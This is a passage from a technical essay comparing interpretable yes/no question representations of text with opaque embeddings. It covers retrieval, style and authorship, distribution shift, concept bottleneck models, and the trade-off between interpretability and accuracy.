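Question sets tend to miss the exact words of a text, as Benara and colleagues found in a search test on 5,210 documents. They had GPT-4 write 2,000 questions and LLaMA-3 8B answer them for every document and for 4,000 search queries. They learned a weight for each question from a quarter of the queries and tested on the rest. The score is the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct document, so a correct document in second place counts as 0.5.

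| Representation | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.37 | 28% |
| 2,000 questions | 0.45 | 34% |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 69% |
| BM25 and questions | 0.80 | 71% |

Adding BM25 word matching to the questions raises their score by 0.35, while adding the questions to BM25 raises its score by only 0.03. The test doesn't include an opaque embedding, so it doesn't show how much of an embedding's advantage comes from words. But it does show that the questions miss important information that anyone can see in the text.

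BM25 uses the same vocabulary as the plain word counts, 27,677 words and word pieces, but scores twice as high because it weights them better. In a common version, a word that occurs in n of N documents has the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)).

BM25 gives a word found in three of 5,210 documents a weight of 7.3 and a word found in half of them a weight of 0.7, so one shared rare word counts as much as about ten common ones. It also limits the credit for repeating a word and corrects for document length.

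The same arithmetic explains why question sets leave such words out. Suppose three of the 5,210 documents mention Kilimanjaro. The answer to "Does the text mention Kilimanjaro?" has an entropy of only 0.007 bits, compared with 0.286 bits for a question that gets a "yes" from 5 per cent of documents. Any method that selects questions for their average usefulness will drop it. But for someone searching for Kilimanjaro, that question narrows 5,210 documents to three. Such questions are short and easy to answer, and the only difficulty is that a set would need tens of thousands of them. BM25 in effect uses only the questions about words in the query.

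CQG-MBQA has the same weakness, but BM25's lead over it varies enormously between datasets. The last column divides BM25's lead over the questions by AnglE's lead over them, using the scores that Sun and colleagues report:

| Dataset | CQG-MBQA | BM25 | AnglE | BM25's lead as a share of AnglE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsSpectrum | 32.30 | 76.42 | 82.87 | 87% |
| SciFact | 32.80 | 68.70 | 74.07 | 87% |
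| NFCorpus | 9.74 | 32.08 | 38.65 | 77% |
| SCIDOCS | 8.67 | 15.78 | 22.98 | 50% |
| FiQA-2018 | 18.63 | 25.14 | 44.84 | 25% |
| MS MARCO (1% sample) | 62.21 | 68.42 | 90.43 | 22% |
| ArguAna | 47.75 | 49.28 | 66.15 | 8% |
| *Average* | 30.30 | 47.97 | 60.00 | 59% |

Word matching does nearly as well as the embedding on news headlines and scientific claims, where a name or technical term often identifies the right document. It helps much less on ArguAna and on the financial questions in FiQA-2018.

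These shares are only suggestive, because BM25 and AnglE may find different documents. A proper test needs a model that combines the answers, the word matches and the embedding. If the embedding adds 0.08 bits to the answers but only 0.03 once the word matches are included, then 0.05 bits were available from words. Some of that could still come from topics the questions didn't cover, since words reveal topics too. Limiting the word matches to names, numbers and rare terms reduces this problem.

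Length and punctuation are simpler because a program can count them exactly and a reader can understand the count. Sound, which helped in the ECoG study, is missing from text embeddings too.

### Style

Style is harder to count than words, but people have names for much of it. Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, built a style representation called LISA from such names. They had GPT-3 describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts and split the descriptions into about 1.3 million short statements, such as "The author is using a casual tone." They trained a smaller model to score how well a statement fits a text, and kept 768 statements as coordinates.

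They tested LISA on STEL, which checks whether a representation can match sentences with the same style. Guessing gives 0.50. The comparison includes LIWC, a program that counts words in fixed categories, and an opaque style embedding by Wegmann and colleagues:

| Representation | Formality | Simplicity | Digits for letters | Contractions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC, counted | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
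| LISA, named | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LISA with learned weights | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Wegmann and colleagues, opaque | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The average gap between LISA and the opaque embedding is only 0.03, but the separate columns are more informative. On contractions such as "don't", simple counting beats both. On formality, counting is barely better than guessing, and LISA recovers about half of the opaque embedding's advantage over chance. A readable representation could include both counts and LISA's features.

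The 0.79 for learned weights is the best result from four versions that Patel and colleagues tried. The others average between 0.70 and 0.73, so its lead over the opaque embedding is weak evidence. On a harder version of the test, where style and content conflict, the opaque embedding scores 0.25 and no version of LISA scores above 0.05. These scores are far below chance, so the opaque embedding and LISA both still match sentences largely by content.

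Some of LISA's losses come from wrong answers. Patel and colleagues inspected 2,000 of its highest-scoring statements and found that 10 per cent were plainly wrong and another 6 per cent reflected spurious associations. "The author uses two exclamation marks" often scores highly for excited texts with no exclamation marks. Across 55 comparisons, the scores correlate with human judgements at 0.34 on average, ranging from 0.79 for sentiment in one set of reviews to almost zero for bad grammar. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3. But Patel and colleagues also gave up some content on purpose. Forensic linguists often rely on how frequently a writer uses particular words or phrases, and a list of 768 statements can't cover all of these.

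Identifying authors is a more demanding test. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, tried six style representations on texts by 40,000 authors of Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia pages. They modelled each author as a mixture of up to seven styles and counted how often the true author was among the eight most likely:

| Representation | Type | True author in top eight |
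|---|---|---|
| NeuroBiber, 96 grammar and word features | Named | 8% |
| LISA | Named | 26% |
| StyleDistance | Opaque | 34% |
| LUAR | Opaque | 57% |
| PCM | Opaque | 69% |
| SADIRI | Opaque | 78% |

Guessing would succeed 0.02 per cent of the time, so even the named features capture a lot of style, though they are still far behind the best embedding. NeuroBiber does better, at 15 per cent, when each text is assigned to the author of the most similar known text, but this doesn't change the ranking much.

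Training and topic could account for some of the 52 points between LISA and SADIRI, so we cannot treat the whole gap as style that has no name. LUAR and SADIRI learned from examples of texts by the same author, while LISA was not trained for this task. StyleDistance, which was trained on artificial texts to separate style from topic, is only 8 points ahead of LISA. Some of the remaining difference could be topic, since people tend to write about the same things. Yadav and colleagues checked this by testing SADIRI on Reddit communities that were missing from an author's training texts. Success fell from 75 to 68 per cent among 2,669 authors, so topic explains some of the score but probably not most of it.

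They also argue that all six representations encode overlapping information, because each successive principal component explains a similar share of the variance in all of them. This doesn't follow, since components are always ordered from largest to smallest, and the shares would correlate strongly even if the contents had nothing in common. A regression from one representation to another would be a better test.

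Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, apply the residual idea directly. Their task is to decide whether two texts have the same author. A program called Gram2vec counts more than 600 features of grammar and word use, and the similarity between the counts gives a first score. A neural network then predicts the error in that score, and the final score is the sum of the two. They measure success with the AUC, the probability that a random pair by the same author scores higher than a random pair by different authors:

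| Dataset | Counted features | LUAR, opaque | Counted features plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu (Russian) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Adding more named features barely helped. These came from ELFEN, a second program that measures things like emotion, readability and richness of vocabulary. The AUC stayed at 0.63 on Reddit and rose by 0.03 on the Amazon reviews and 0.01 on the fan fiction.

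This comparison isn't quite fair, so it may overstate how much content resists naming. The counted features all have equal weight in the similarity score, while the neural network learned from 50,000 labelled pairs. Learned weights might make the same counts much more accurate. The correction also takes the counted features as input, along with the neural embedding, so some of its benefit may come from weighting named features better.

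Zeng and colleagues report an "interpretability confidence" for each decision, meant to show how much of it rests on the counted features. It averages 0.65 on Reddit. In one of their examples, the counted features give a similarity of 0.20, which wrongly suggests different authors, and a correction of 0.82 reverses the decision. The interpretability confidence is still 1.20 ÷ (1.20 + 0.82) = 0.59, so a high value doesn't mean that the counted features determined the outcome.

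### Signals spread over many features

A combination of features may have no name even when each feature does. Suppose 100 unrelated word habits, such as a slight preference for "however" over "but", each correlate at 0.05 with the target. Each explains only 0.25 per cent of the variance, but together they explain 25 per cent. With 1,000 texts, chance produces correlations of about 0.03, so a method that selects questions one at a time will drop many of the useful ones. An embedding may contain the weighted sum of all 100 habits in a single direction, whose correlation of 0.5 with the target is easy to detect. A question that states this sum has to list all 100 habits and their weights, and a question that lists only ten captures at most 2.5 per cent of the variance.

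An author's style seems to work partly like this. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model on each of eight authors and attributed new text to the author whose model predicted it best, which was correct for all eight. The method still detected differences between authors, though less well, when the texts contained only function words such as "the" and "of", or only the other words, so neither kind of word carries the whole signal. But individual words are readable, so a long list of word counts with learned weights might recover much of it.

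A more radical possibility is that the ingredients themselves have no names because people can't perceive them. The best-known evidence comes from images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but a neural network assigned them to another class. For example, they changed a picture of a dog so that the network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did the same for the rest of the training set and trained a new network on these images, whose labels looked wrong to a person.

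The new network nevertheless classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A network trained on the original images reached 95.3 per cent. In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled cats. A network that relied on visible features would label ordinary dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained this way still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, more than four times the chance rate. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs, and a question that people answer by looking at the picture could not capture them.

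Later work qualifies this but doesn't refute it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some altered images exploit a flaw in one network and contain no useful pattern. Such images can't explain the training result, because a new network would not learn to recognise dogs from another network's flaw. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the patterns accompany visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem. In an experiment discussed in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed the machine's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

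None of these percentages carry over to text, where a reader can see every word. But a reader can easily overlook a small shift in how often words occur, or a property that matters by degree. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) offers some evidence on degree. It sorted texts into ten levels by how strongly they activate a sparse autoencoder feature, and tested whether a text embedding model could tell the levels apart. The model could distinguish the strongest level, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70, but was close to chance (0.50) on the others. The middle levels may therefore carry information that a feature name based on the strongest examples doesn't describe. However, the paper suggests that its test was too weak, partly because the small embedding model gave too little weight to the words that activated the feature.

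We can test whether a remaining signal needs a long description by varying the description's length. For each text, we record how much adding the embedding raises or lowers the prediction made from the yes/no answers alone. We then give a language model examples from the whole range of these values and have it describe what distinguishes high values from low ones in at most 10, 50 or 250 words. Another judge uses each description to rate new texts, and we correlate those ratings with the recorded values. If the correlations were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the descriptions would capture 4, 16 and 36 per cent of the signal's variance, so the content could be put into words but not into a short question. If all three correlations were near zero, this language model would have failed to describe the signal, although a specialist reading the same texts might still succeed.

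For style, we can also run the test in the other direction. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) trained a model to turn a style embedding into a written instruction, using 1,010 named style features, and then had a language model write new text from that instruction. If the new text's embedding is close to the original, the instruction captured most of the style that the embedding encodes. If it is far away, either the instruction left something out or the language model failed to follow it. A person can help determine which happened by checking whether the new text follows the instruction.

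## Checking whether the gap holds on new kinds of data

A question set that misses some of an author's style on Reddit may miss more of it in emails, or less. Most of the gaps so far come from test texts of the same kind as the training texts. To find out whether a gap holds elsewhere, we fit both predictors on the original kind of data, leave them unchanged, and score them on both kinds:

home gap = predictive gap on new texts of the original kind

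shifted gap = predictive gap on texts of another kind

change in the gap = shifted gap − home gap.

The other texts may come from a different hospital, year, topic or language. The target can also change, as it did in the move from fMRI to ECoG.

Suppose we train on notes from one hospital to predict readmission, then test at that hospital and at a second one. These are the accuracies in per cent:

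| | Home hospital | Second hospital | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Answers | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Gap | 5 | −2 | |

The embedding leads by 5 points at the first hospital and trails by 2 at the second, a change of −7 points. This shows that the predictor fitted to the answers transferred better between these two hospitals, but not that the embedding contains less information about readmission at the second. If classifiers on that embedding produce the answers, the embedding still contains all the information in the answers, and it trails because the weights learned at the first hospital don't suit the second.

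Chance also affects these gaps. Suppose each test set has 500 patients, and exactly one of the two predictors is right for 20 per cent of them. The 95 per cent interval for the shifted gap then runs from about −6 to 2, so the embedding may not trail at all. The interval for the change runs from about −12.5 to −1.5, which is good evidence that the gap shrank at this second hospital, but not that it would shrink at a third. The gap can also shrink to zero because both predictors have dropped to guessing, which would not be a success.

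### Three causes and a check for each

Predictions from the answers can be less accurate at the second hospital for three reasons. Its doctors may use abbreviations that the answerer misreads. The answers may be right but relate differently to the target. For example, if the second hospital sends nurses to patients who live alone, living alone may no longer predict readmission there. Finally, many of its patients may struggle to follow instructions in English, which none of the questions cover. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three failures for concept bottleneck models on images.

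To check for wrong answers, we can re-answer the questions by hand for a sample of notes from both hospitals and feed the corrected answers to the unchanged predictor. The sample includes the home hospital because corrected answers may raise the score there too. Few studies can check every question. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which uses a language model to extract concepts from clinical notes, compared three of those concepts with expert labels because validating all of them was infeasible.

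To check whether the relation to the target has changed, we keep the questions and the answerer the same, refit only the final predictor on labelled notes from the second hospital, and test it on other notes from there. Refitting can also compensate for consistent mistakes by the answerer, such as always confusing two conditions, so we should ideally correct the answers first. We also need to refit the embedding's predictor on the same notes.

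In the example, the results at the second hospital might be:

| | Answers | Embedding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors from the home hospital | 72 | 70 | −2 |
| Answers corrected by hand | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| Both final predictors refitted | 78 | 84 | 6 |

The embedding regains its lead once both predictors are refitted on local notes, so the negative gap came from the embedding predictor's old weights. If the gap at the original hospital is 4 points with corrected answers and a refitted predictor, the extra 2 points at the second hospital suggest that the questions cover less of what matters there. Both refits need plenty of notes, because a small sample favours the predictor with fewer inputs.

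We can also check coverage without labels. We train one classifier to tell the two hospitals' notes apart from the answers, and another to do it from the embedding. If only the second succeeds, the notes differ in some way that the answers don't capture, though the difference may be irrelevant to readmission. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) did something close to this for text written by AI. A language model labelled 10,000 sentences with 512 features, half about substance and half about style. Half the sentences came from an ordinary prompt and half from a prompt designed to fool a detector. The style features told the two kinds of sentence apart with an AUC of 0.85, and the substance features with only 0.69, so a question set limited to substance would have missed much of the change.

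### Why named features might transfer better or worse

The argument that yes/no questions transfer better to new data is that an embedding also carries accidental cues. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, describe two X-ray examples. Pneumonia classifiers could identify the hospital an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The AUC of a hip-fracture classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.52, close to chance, once researchers matched the patients on personal and hospital variables. If sicker patients go to one hospital, a predictor can score well on the original data by recognising the hospital. A list of medical questions gives it fewer ways to recognise the hospital than an embedding does.

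However, training can also remove such cues from an embedding without any yes/no questions. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) trained clinical embeddings to hide which hospital a record came from. This raised the AUC at a hospital left out of training by 2.3 points compared with standard training.

The opposite argument is that the questions were written for one domain. A list written for chest X-rays may omit whatever distinguishes patients in another clinic, while an embedding model trained on very varied text has probably processed similar cases. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) argues that language-model embeddings transfer well between datasets because the models can process any medical code that has a text description.

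Named features can also be accidental cues. Wu and colleagues predicted 221 diagnoses from CT scans using a representation built from phrases in radiology reports, then checked which phrase mattered most for each diagnosis. A phrase about calcified arteries mattered most for 20 of them, including urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. It may just indicate age. Because the cue had a name, the team could find and remove it. When they allowed only phrases that clinicians accepted as evidence, the average AUC for 86 diagnoses rose from 0.741 to 0.751.

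### The background-shift experiment

In the classic experiment on this, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. In training, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen type of place, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. For testing, they shuffled the pairings, so a cuckoo that always appeared on a forest path in training might appear in a coffee shop.

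They compared a standard network with three bottleneck models that first predict 112 named features, such as wing colour. The *independent* model's final predictor learned from the true features, the *sequential* model's from the predicted ones, and the *joint* model learned both steps together. These are the error rates in per cent:

| Model | Original photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
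| Standard | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The standard network leads by 2 to 7 points on the original photographs and trails by 13 to 15 after the shuffle. Koh and colleagues attribute this to many species sharing each feature. Black wings, for example, appear on many backgrounds during training, so the background is a poor predictor of them.

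The two columns don't show exactly how much the gap changed, because the first uses the original photographs instead of birds pasted onto their training backgrounds. On those backgrounds, the standard network's lead would probably be larger, since the background indicates the species. The bottleneck models also got nearly half the birds wrong, and their error rate on the features rose from about 3 to 7 per cent. Koh and colleagues warn that they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

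### Concepts that transfer worse

Choi and colleagues' results support that warning. They compared a linear predictor on a frozen image embedding with several concept models built on the same embedding. In the version closest to a question set, GPT-3 proposed the concepts. The table shows the accuracies in per cent, with the gaps calculated from them. A positive change means that the concepts transferred worse than the embedding:

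| Dataset | What changes | Embedding, home and shifted | Concepts, home and shifted | Home gap | Shifted gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Image quality | 93.26, 84.11 | 95.24, 81.22 | −1.98 | 2.89 | 4.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image quality | 66.67, 55.30 | 68.36, 52.16 | −1.69 | 3.14 | 4.83 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 97.43, 54.10 | 98.80, 46.18 | −1.37 | 7.92 | 9.29 |
| Metashift | Background | 97.27, 80.39 | 98.02, 83.72 | −0.75 | −3.33 | −2.58 |
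| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 92.14, 93.69 | 94.19, 91.75 | −2.05 | 1.94 | 3.99 |

The concepts outperform the embedding on all five datasets before the shift but do worse on four of them after it. A general-purpose list of concepts also transferred worse than the embedding on the same four. Waterbirds and Koh and colleagues' test both put birds on new backgrounds, but they give opposite results. One likely reason is that people labelled Koh and colleagues' features, which describe only the bird, while Choi and colleagues computed concept scores from an embedding that also encodes the background. The opaque models also differ, since Koh and colleagues trained their whole standard network on the misleading pictures, while Choi and colleagues left the embedding frozen.

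Choi and colleagues then adapted the concept models to the new data without using its true labels. When the background had changed, adjusting only the final predictor improved results about as much as their full method. When the image quality or the hospital had changed, correcting the concept scores helped most. The first two causes therefore seem separable in practice.

### Medical questions with the confound reversed

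*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to using yes/no questions. GPT-4 used articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, to write 150 questions for each type of image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" for chest X-rays. For each question, a classifier estimated the probability of "yes" from the image's embedding. The classifiers were trained on a separate collection of images with reports or captions.

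The team then built ten datasets with a deliberate confound. For example, all the positive training images came from one hospital and all the negative ones from another, and in the test data it was the other way round. Other datasets used age, sex, race or skin colour in the same way. The table shows average accuracies in per cent, along with results on ten ordinary datasets without a deliberate confound:

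| Model | X-rays: home | X-rays: reversed | X-rays: ordinary | Skin: home | Skin: reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor on the embedding | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| 150 questions | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Concepts with an opaque residual | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| Opaque features trained on the concept data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |

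(The 71.9 is the average of the five skin results. Yang and colleagues' summary prints 70.5, which doesn't match them.)

On X-rays, the embedding scores 5.5 points higher than the questions on data like the training data, but 28.1 points lower when the confound is reversed. Its score then is 30.7 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so its predictor is clearly relying on the confound. The questions were also affected when the confound was age, scoring 38.8 per cent, probably because some of the findings they cover are more common in older people.

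The last row, an opaque network trained on the same data as the question classifiers, shows that much of this advantage doesn't depend on readable answers. The network gains 24.4 of the 28.1 points on X-rays, though it does worse on the ordinary datasets, and only 7.0 of the 19.8 points on skin images. A language model also specified whether each answer should count for or against a diagnosis, which is help the embedding's predictor didn't have. A complete reversal is much harsher than an ordinary move between hospitals, so these figures are better evidence of which way the gap can move than of how far it usually moves.

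The third row shows the risk of adding an opaque residual to the concepts, which raised accuracy on the original kind of data but removed the whole advantage under the reversal. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found a related problem when they added noise to images. Even after they corrected every concept, models with an unnamed channel remained less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, because the channel still carried the effects of the noise. After the same corrections, a plain bottleneck model was equally accurate on both.

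One remedy multiplies each concept's unnamed part by 1 − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the predicted answer. At a probability of 0.9 the model keeps 53 per cent of the unnamed part, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The method relies on the model becoming less certain when the data change, which happened in the tests of this remedy but may not always happen.

### The evidence for text

There is very little direct evidence for questions about text. A direct test would need scores for both the answers and the embedding, on the original data and on shifted data. The closest recent studies each lack some of these scores.

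Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, had a language model write 50 open questions about admission notes, such as "what is the patient's age?", and answer them for every patient. A smaller model then predicted death in intensive care from the answers. With questions and answers from Qwen, the best AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.882 for a model trained on the full notes. With LLaMA, it was 0.860 compared with 0.889. The paper claims that the standard format improves generalisation between record systems, but it tests only one database, MIMIC-III. The gaps of 1.3 and 2.9 points were therefore measured on the same database used for training.

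Between 40 and 50 per cent of the answers were "N/A", because the question didn't apply or the note lacked the information. A rise in that share at another hospital would be an early sign of poor coverage. The pattern of "N/A" answers could also be an accidental cue, because it partly reflects what each hospital records.

*SMI* (2026) builds patient representations from a medical ontology and measures how much their distribution shifts from one hospital to another. The average shift was 50.77, compared with 74.06 for BioBERT, an opaque model trained on biomedical text. But a representation can be stable because it contains little information. For example, a representation that was identical for every patient would not shift between hospitals, but it would be useless for prediction.

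*Data Curation Matters* (2025) suggests the opposite. It compares text embeddings of table rows with methods that use the named columns directly, when the data come from different states. XGBoost on the named columns had the highest accuracy in only 6 per cent of cases, less often than any of the embeddings, while logistic regression remained competitive at 17 per cent. However, the columns contain recorded facts, so this comparison leaves out the errors a language model makes when it answers questions about an unfamiliar kind of text.

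## Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

Yes/no questions can in principle capture everything in a text. Seven are enough to identify one character from an alphabet of 128, which includes a blank for texts that end early. The first could be "Is the first character in the first half of the alphabet?". A text of up to 1,000 characters needs 7,000 questions, fewer than the 9,614 in CQG-MBQA. Each question is short and easy to understand, and a program can answer it without error. The answers determine the whole text, so no embedding computed from the text can add information, and the missing information I(Y;Z|A) is zero for every target.

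The argument proves that the yes/no format itself loses no information, but it ignores whether the answers are useful. To predict readmission from these answers, a predictor would have to extract the note's meaning from its letters, which a linear predictor can't do. The answers also wouldn't explain a prediction, because they only spell out the original note letter by letter.

### Four limits that create a trade-off

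In practice, we want the questions to be few, short, understandable and reliably answerable. Without any one of these limits, there is a trick that removes all the missing information:

| Limit dropped | Trick |
|---|---|
| Few | Ask about every character |
| Short | Ask one question that lists every text in the collection that should get a "yes" |
| Understandable | Ask "Is coordinate 17 of the embedding above 0.02?", and so on for enough coordinates and values |
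| Reliably answerable | Ask "Will this patient return to hospital within 30 days?" |

The last question would predict readmission perfectly if anyone could answer it from the admission note.

Whether accuracy and interpretability trade off therefore depends on how strictly we set these limits. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) makes the general point that the trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and its size is the accuracy lost by requiring interpretability. A measured accuracy gap can be larger than this loss, because better questions may exist within the same limits. For example, one question set scores 12 points below CQG-MBQA on similarity. Anyone who had tested only that set would have wrongly attributed those 12 points to interpretability.

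### The dispute over the trade-off

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is often a myth for data with meaningful features, such as a table of a patient's age, diagnoses and test results. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) notes that she gives examples of interpretable models that match the best opaque ones, and others where choosing an interpretable model improved performance. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports the same view about the tables that lenders use.

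The evidence on whether interpretability costs accuracy is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The best opaque method, random forests, beat the best transparent one by less than 5 per cent in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC on average. The survey calls this difference modest, but an AUC gap close to 0.1 could mean a drop from 0.85 to 0.75. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* calls the superiority of opaque models a myth, but acknowledges that they are more expressive than traditional linear models when training data are plentiful.

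Rudin's argument concerns predictors that start from a table, so it doesn't cover what is lost when an answerer turns text into a table of answers. A simple predictor could do as well as a complicated one on those answers, as she argues, while the embedding remains far ahead of both. Suppose the held-out log loss is 0.70 bits for a linear predictor on the answers, 0.69 for a flexible one and 0.60 for the embedding. Using the linear predictor then accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.10-bit gap.

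The mathematical argument for a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy is that restricting a model cannot reduce the lowest achievable error, because the best restricted model is still available without the restriction. Critics reply that a restriction can still reduce the error in practice when there is little training data.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite and colleagues show how both arguments can be right. They take a class of models and its interpretable subset, and split the error of a trained model into two parts:

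error = lowest error of any model in the class + extra error of the trained model.

The lowest error that any model in the class can achieve is the *approximation error*. The fitted model's additional error is the *estimation error*, which arises because the training data are limited. Restricting the class to its interpretable subset can't lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, since a smaller class has fewer ways to fit coincidences in the data. The restriction reduces accuracy only if it raises the approximation error by more than it lowers the estimation error.

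The earlier formula for regression without a penalty gives an example. Say that with unlimited data, 35 answers would explain 40 per cent of the target's variance and 1,024 embedding coordinates would explain 50 per cent. As shares of the variance, the approximation errors are then 0.60 and 0.50, and the rest depends on the number of training texts:

| Training texts | Estimation error, answers | Estimation error, embedding | Total error, answers | Total error, embedding |
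|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 6,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

With 2,000 texts, the embedding predicts worse than guessing the average. It matches the yes/no questions at about 6,000 texts and leads them by 0.09 at 50,000. Ridge regression would reduce the embedding's estimation error, so it would match the questions with fewer texts.

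The 35 questions in the brain study probably benefited in this way when the training data was only five stories. CQG-MBQA can't benefit on similarity, retrieval or clustering, because those tasks involve no fitted weights.

Even with little data, simplicity may bring no advantage. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if the opaque class can predict almost perfectly, the bound on its error can shrink in proportion to capacity ÷ n, where n is the number of training examples and capacity measures how flexible the class is. If the interpretable class can't get close to perfect, its bound shrinks only in proportion to √(capacity ÷ n). With 10,000 examples, and leaving out constants, an opaque class with a capacity of 1,000 and an interpretable class with a capacity of 100 both get a bound of 0.1.

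This analysis assumes that every interpretable model belongs to the larger class. Linear predictors on the answers are not a subset of linear predictors on the embedding, so the answer about sarcasm could beat the embedding even with unlimited data. The analysis also assumes that the training data do not influence which models count as interpretable. Researchers who use the training data to choose 35 questions out of 606 violate this assumption, and their estimation error will be larger than for a list of 35 fixed in advance.

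Requiring a readable rule can also make an accurate model harder to find. Some readable rules have the form "yes if A or B or C", where each letter stands for a combination of answers, such as "frail and living alone". Even if one such rule predicts perfectly, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find an accurate rule of this form unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. An efficient algorithm can learn an accurate rule if the rule may instead require many conditions to hold at once, each of the form "this or this or this". With 35 questions, there are about 343,000 such conditions to choose from, and the finished rule may be far too long to read. A gap in accuracy may therefore remain even when a good readable rule exists, because nobody has found it.

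### Counting what a reader has to read

To measure the trade-off, we need a number for readability. Sun and colleagues define the *cognitive load* of a comparison as the number of questions with a "yes" for both texts. In symbols, for answer vectors u and v,

cognitive load = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ.

They report these averages over the seven similarity datasets. QAEmb-MBQA is their baseline with questions written from sample texts, and for the bag of tokens the load is the number of shared word pieces:

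| Representation | Cognitive load | Share of the question list | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of tokens | 6 | – | 56.22 |
| CQG-MBQA | 449 | 4.7% | 77.60 |
| QAEmb-MBQA | 1,467 | 13.8% | 65.20 |

At five seconds per question, it would take 37 minutes to read why CQG-MBQA considers two sentences similar, and about two hours for QAEmb-MBQA.

CQG-MBQA has both a lower load and a higher score than QAEmb-MBQA, so better questions can improve accuracy and readability together. The two conflict when we change only the number of questions, not the kind. If two texts share a "yes" on 4.7 per cent of the questions whatever the length of the list, 3,000 questions give a load of about 140. The similarity score levels off at roughly that length, so most of the load of 449 adds very little accuracy. But reducing the load to ten would mean cutting the list to 214 questions, and the score is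 still rising well beyond that length.

The measure ignores questions with a "yes" for only one text, although these keep the similarity below 1. In the earlier example of two texts with 100 and 64 "yes" answers, 40 of them shared, the load is 40, but another 84 questions lower the similarity to 0.5. The measure also treats all items as equally informative. Six shared word pieces are quick to read, but they explain little if they include "the" and "is".

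Oda and colleagues extend the measure to retrieval and clustering. For retrieval, they count the questions that get a "yes" for both the query and its top-ranked passage. For clustering, they count only the questions that get a "yes" for every text in the cluster. This makes large clusters look easy to read, because few questions count. If each text independently has a 95 per cent chance of getting a "yes" to a question, that question has less than a 1 per cent chance of counting in a cluster of 100 texts.

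### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold τ for a "yes" is a simple way to lower the load. A question counts only if the lower of its two probabilities, one for each text, exceeds τ. If these lower values are 0.90, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35 for five questions, the load is 5 at τ = 0.3, 3 at τ = 0.5 and 1 at τ = 0.7.

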